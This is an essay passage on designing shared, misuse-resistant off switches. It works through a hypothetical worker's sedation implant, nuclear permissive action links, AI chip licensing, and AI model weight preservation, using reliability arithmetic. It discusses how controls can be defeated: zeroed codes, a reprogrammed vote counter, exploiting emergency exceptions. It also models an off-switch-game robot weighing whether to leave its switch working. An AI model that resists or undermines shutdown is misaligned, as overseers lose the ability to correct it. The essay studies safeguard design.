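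A wrongful shutdown now requires two of the three people to make a mistake at once. The duty officer and the doctor both do so 2% × 2% = 0.04% of the time, and Ruth's mistakes coincide with each of theirs 0.02% of the time, for a total of about 0.08%. A missed shutdown requires two of the three to fail. The rates for the three pairs add up to 1% + 3% + 3% = 7%, but this triple-counts the 0.3% of cases in which all three fail, so the correct figure is 7% − 2 × 0.3% = 6.4%. Both results are better than the duty officer's own 2% and 10%. No way of dividing the switch between two people improved on both of those rates.

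Shannon (1958) describes John von Neumann's work on whether a designer can build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) showed that enough relays (electrically operated switches), properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however poor the relays. A panel of people can likewise be more reliable than its members. If triggering the implant required any three of five people with the duty officer's error rates, wrongful shutdowns would fall to about 0.008% and missed ones to 0.9%.

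Relays don't have a boss, though. If the doctor works for the director, or simply trusts the duty officer's judgement, the third button adds little:

| Arrangement | Wrongful shutdowns | Missed shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer alone | 2% | 10% |
| Two of three, doctor decides independently | 0.08% | 6.4% |
| Two of three, doctor copies the duty officer half the time | 1.04% | 8.2% |
| Two of three, doctor always copies the duty officer | 2% | 10% |

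In the last row, the duty officer effectively has two votes, and Ruth's no longer matters.

An independent doctor makes the most difference on the morning of the audit. If the duty officer obeys the director and presses, Ruth loses consciousness only if she or the doctor also presses by mistake. The chance of that is 2.98%, compared with 100% if the duty officer could act alone. But if Ruth is delirious, attacks a colleague and refuses to press, the duty officer and the doctor must both act. As a result, 19% of these emergencies go unanswered, compared with 10% if the duty officer could act alone, which puts the colleague at greater risk.

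This safeguard also depends on the device that counts the votes. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed computers that take a majority vote among three identical modules. They first assumed a perfect voting circuit, then examined how an imperfect one would affect reliability. At the station, the receiver in Ruth's implant counts the signals, so anyone who can reprogram it to accept one signal as two can regain sole control of the switch.

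### Codes for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons must always be usable when properly ordered and never be used otherwise, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that states which let lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis risk an escalation that nobody intended. But a state that lets only one person give the order risks losing that person or the codes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that doctors treating President Reagan after he was shot in 1981 threw away his clothes with his code card inside, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin.

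The best-known safeguard is the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks after inspectors visited its nuclear weapons in Europe around 1960. They found nuclear-armed aircraft on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine standing guard. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020) lists a presidential memorandum of 6 June 1962 on fitting the links to weapons in NATO. Some locks let two people each hold half the code, so that neither could unlock the weapon alone.

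The armed forces resisted the locks for years, and accepted them partly because a locked weapon was safer to move out of its depot in a crisis. But in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the launch checklists for some missiles required crews to confirm that the unlock code was set to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not contradict Blair's account of how crews set the locks. If he was right, people who feared a missed launch more than a wrongful one had made the locks useless without removing them. A duty officer might similarly defeat the safeguard by taping the doctor's code to the monitor.

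The locks protect against people who have no authority. War on the Rocks, a national-security site, notes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president authorises it. They would stop a thief or a rogue pilot, but not the president, whose order comes with the codes and, as Knight-Boyle explains, needs nobody's approval. A coded lock on Ruth's transmitter would likewise stop a prankster but would not protect her from the director.

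Central control also causes delays. In 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Two years later, President Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a subordinate commander could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. President Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968, and the last such authority seems to have ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle says better warning and communications made this possible. Similarly, if the station's only link to the doctor is a bad telephone line, there is a reason to let the duty officer act alone. A reliable video link would weaken that reason.

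### Chips that need permission to run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites permissive action links as a precedent for sharing control over AI. One of its speculative proposals would modify AI chips so that they begin a large job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, have approved it with cryptographic signatures. In another, each chip would carry a licence that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired.

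Requiring several people to agree before a bomb arms protects against misuse, because an idle bomb harms nobody. The same arrangement has the opposite effect for a subject that wants to keep running, because misuse then means stopping it. Suppose three parties must all sign before a system can run. Like the duty officer, each refuses 2% of the time when it should sign, and signs 10% of the time when it should refuse. One refusal stops the system, so wrongful stops rise to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, while missed stops fall to 0.1%. That may be the right choice for a dangerous training run, but protecting the system against misuse would require several parties to sign the order to stop.

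Sastry and colleagues acknowledge many dangers, and that nobody has shown the mechanisms would work. Hackers, or an AI system pursuing its own aims, might use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down computing that people rely on, and officials might abuse it. Shared control could spread power out, but it could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. Those parties would need to know what they were voting on, and companies might want to keep those details secret.

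They would therefore consider remote disabling only where the expected harm is extremely high. They also recommend exempting consumer hardware from the controls, reviewing them at least once a year, and providing for judicial review, whistleblower protection and inspectors inside the regulator. They disagreed with one another about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

American lawmakers have since proposed simpler arrangements. The House's AI Kill Switch Act leaves the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult other officials but doesn't give them a vote. Senator Kennedy's bill and California's recommendations don't divide the decision among several parties either. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission were still only a suggestion when Nitzberg described them in 2026.

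### Grounds that the person at the switch can check

The station could forbid the duty officer to use the switch for any reason except delirium. The rule would help if the director openly asked to have Ruth put under because an auditor had arrived. It would help less if he claimed that Ruth was delirious, and it would do nothing if the duty officer obeyed improper orders anyway, as the deputy did in Maryland.

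The American armed forces rely heavily on this safeguard. Service members must refuse illegal orders, including orders to launch nuclear weapons. But Knight-Boyle points out that the crews in underground launch centres would not know why the president gave the order or whether an attack was coming. Only senior officers at the command centre, and probably the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to object. Refusing a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, so an officer who isn't sure whether an order is legal has a strong reason to obey.

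Ruth is better protected because the duty officer can see her. If the director says she is delirious and the monitor shows her calmly labelling test tubes, the duty officer has a concrete reason to object. The monitor would protect her much less if the director said she was hiding early symptoms, since she would look the same whether or not it was true.

Strict grounds for using the switch fail in emergencies that nobody foresaw. For example, a new compound might make Ruth calmly open the wrong valve, and a duty officer who took the rule literally would not stop her.

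### Asking someone outside

Another safeguard would require the director and the duty officer to get an outsider's approval before each press. This stops more misuse than the two-of-three rule, because Ruth's mistakes can no longer help the director. If the doctor is the outsider, an order from the director succeeds only when the doctor wrongly agrees, which happens in 2% of cases. But 19% of all emergencies go unanswered, rather than 19% of those in which Ruth refuses to press.

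There are similar proposals for nuclear weapons. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a nuclear first strike is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defence secretary confirm that an order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle objects that officials would have to decide whether those conditions held, which could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. She also thinks that giving unelected officials an effective veto would be undemocratic and probably unconstitutional.

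The choice of outsider matters at least as much. A president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss one who refuses. If the director can also appoint and dismiss the doctor, the doctor may well do whatever the duty officer does. An outsider appointed by someone else isn't always safe either. In Zittrain's Security Council version of the tank switch, a country's protection depended on having an ally with a veto.

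Exceptions for emergencies are hard to avoid, and a controller can exploit them. When Britain asked for a say over American nuclear strikes from bases on its territory, the United States promised a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". NATO's members got a promise of consultation "if time permits". If the director needs the doctor's agreement only when there is time to ask, he will say there was no time. The station could let the duty officer press first but require the doctor's approval within a few minutes, so that the exception expires.

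### Waiting before the switch works

A delay can limit misuse of the remote off switch in electricity meters. In *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper with Shailendra Fuloria, Anderson worried that an attacker could take over a supplier's control system and cut off millions of homes. Energy companies mainly wanted the switch so they could move customers with unpaid bills to prepayment. Anderson suggested that the meter warn the customer and wait perhaps fourteen days before making this change. An attack that used this command would then become obvious days before anyone lost power.

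A delay like that would defeat the director's plan, because Ruth would have met the auditor long before the implant acted. It would also make the implant useless during an attack of delirium. Anderson saw the same problem with power cuts. Suppliers might have to order them without two weeks' notice during a shortage, and an attacker would use the faster command needed for such cuts.

He also noticed that a controller may not need the off switch to get the same effect. A supplier could set the price so high that the customer's credit would run out almost immediately. At the station, the director could send Ruth to a distant storeroom for the morning. A delay on the switch doesn't affect these substitutes unless the rules also count them as shutdowns.

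Giving every customer an emergency "on" switch would not work either, Anderson argued, partly because criminals might use it to avoid prepayment. The switch would be a veto, with the same drawback as Ruth's. He suggested gentler measures, such as the red button on some prepayment meters that releases about 20 extra kilowatt-hours, enough to keep the lights on until the customer can buy more. The regulator could also hold a key that moves a hacked company's customers to another supplier, with a limit of a few thousand customers a day to reduce the damage a thief could do with the key before somebody noticed.

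### Shutdowns that someone can undo

A subject has less reason to resist a shutdown that does less lasting damage. In the off-switch game, the robot that was 95% sure of its action waited if 9.5 × *m* was less than 1, so it tolerated a misuse rate of up to about 10.5%. If 80% of what a wrongful shutdown destroys can be recovered, each misused press does only a fifth as much lasting damage. The robot then waits if 1.9 × *m* is less than 1, so it tolerates a misuse rate of up to about 53%. Once it can recover about 90%, it will leave the switch working however often the director misuses it.

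The director may misuse a reversible switch more often because he thinks it does no harm. If he does so more than five times as often, the robot loses more than it did when the damage was permanent.

The implant can fully reverse Ruth's unconsciousness, but how much she recovers depends on what she was going to do. If the director makes her unconscious during an ordinary morning, she can finish her work after lunch. If he does it while the auditor is in the building and the auditor leaves at noon, waking her at one o'clock recovers very little.

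A system that is paused may also fail to restart. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Chiefs' staff, told Knight-Boyle that the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles are meant to stay on all the time and fairly often won't restart after maintenance. He gave this as one reason to keep the missiles on alert, even though taking them off would give a president more time to decide. Controllers should test that a system can restart before they promise that pausing it is harmless.

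An AI model's shutdown can be reversed only if its weights are kept. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of models it has released and of those in significant internal use from then on. It tried out its retirement interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about being retired but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests.

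Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not cover unreleased models without significant internal use, and it guarantees that weights will be stored but not that the models will be run. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent first steps, beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs, but thought much more remained to be done, especially on access to older models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are.

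In an update on 25 February 2026, Anthropic went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It had retired the model on 5 January but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request. The model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff can veto an essay but post the rest unedited. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for every model.

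Keeping the weights does not hinder an emergency shutdown, because the company can still stop every running copy at once. But someone may later steal a stored model or restart it before anyone has fixed the fault.

### Records and penalties

A log can make misuse easier to prove. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so an outsider with a copy of yesterday's last code can tell if someone has altered an entry made before then. Sastry and colleagues mention chips that would log their own workloads for a regulator to check later, while protecting privacy. Similar chips could record every order to stop.

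With this log, the director could not add Ruth's "request" after the auditor complained, but he could still enter a false request when the switch was pressed, and the log would preserve it. The transmitter should therefore automatically record each press in the log and store the monitor's footage with the entry.

A log protects Ruth only if the director fears the consequences of somebody reading it. Suppose, as before, that the auditor's visit could cost him 500. If he has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 2,500 to deter him. If the log raises that chance to 80%, a penalty above 625 is enough. Judge Nalley received a fine and a year of probation long after the shock, and a director facing prison over his records might willingly accept the same punishment.

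Recording a press takes almost no time, but penalties can make an honest duty officer hesitate. If a wrongful press and a missed emergency bring the same penalty, the officer should press once an attack seems more likely than not. If the penalty for a wrongful press is four times as large, the officer has reason to wait until the chance of an attack is above 80%, by which time Ruth may have hurt someone. The station should punish lies about the reason for a press and treat honest mistakes leniently. It should also protect an officer who refuses an order in good faith, since otherwise obeying is always safer for the officer.

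### A quick pause and a slow deletion

The safeguards that cost the most in an emergency are outside approval and delay. Neither costs much once Ruth is unconscious, because she can't hurt anyone while people argue about what to do next. The station could therefore let the duty officer stop her quickly but briefly, and require more agreement the longer the shutdown lasts:

| Measure | Who can order it | Limit | How it ends |
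|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The duty officer alone, for a danger visible on the monitor | One hour at a time, two hours in any 30 days | By itself, or when the doctor wakes her |
| Longer pause | The duty officer and the doctor together | One day at a time | By itself, or when either of them wakes her |
| Permanent shutdown | An outside panel, after 14 days' notice and a hearing | None | It doesn't |

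For an AI system, permanent shutdown means deleting every copy of the weights. The nearest equivalent for Ruth is leaving her unconscious indefinitely. She would be awake at the hearing and could present her evidence about the exposure records. Someone other than the director would appoint the doctor and the panel, and the implant would need a timer so that waking her no longer depended on the control room.

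In a real attack, the duty officer presses the switch and Ruth loses consciousness ten seconds later. The duty officer still misses 10% of emergencies. If the delirium lasts longer than an hour, the duty officer has the first hour to reach the doctor and can use the second if the doctor doesn't answer.

On the morning of the audit, the director orders a pause at nine and says that Ruth is delirious. The transmitter alerts the doctor, who looks at the footage, sees nothing wrong and wakes her. If the doctor is asleep, Ruth wakes at ten, or at eleven if the director uses both hours, in which case an auditor who leaves at half past ten will miss her. The station could mostly fix this problem by also requiring auditors to speak to anyone paused during their visit, because pausing Ruth would then draw the auditor's attention to her.

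The director might also try to get rid of Ruth through repeated pauses. Without the two-hour limit, the duty officer could press the switch again a minute after she woke and keep her paused for 60 minutes out of every 61, or 98% of the time. No single press would look permanent, and the panel would never meet. With the limit, the duty officer alone can keep her paused for less than 0.3% of the month.

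That limit raises the chance of a missed shutdown from 10% to 19% once the two hours are used up, because the duty officer then needs the doctor's agreement even in a real attack. If one attack in ten happens after that, the average chance is 10.9%. The doctor could reduce the added risk by restoring the two hours after checking that the earlier pauses were justified.

A company can effectively delete an AI model without repeatedly pressing a switch, by storing the weights and never running them or by running the model too slowly for anyone to use. The rules would have to count both as pauses. But companies often retire models because they are expensive to run, and a hearing for each would be a heavy burden. A reasonable compromise is to let the company retire a model for ordinary business reasons and give an outsider the power to restart it briefly, for instance to question a model that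 had reported fraud.

Deletion might sometimes be urgent, for instance if a thief were already copying a dangerous model's weights. The company could then destroy the copies on its own machines at once, as long as an outsider held a sealed copy. Anderson suggested something similar for the meters' backup keys, which would stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release them. A thief could also steal the sealed copy, so if the model is dangerous enough, the panel may have good reason to shorten the notice period and agree to delete that copy too.
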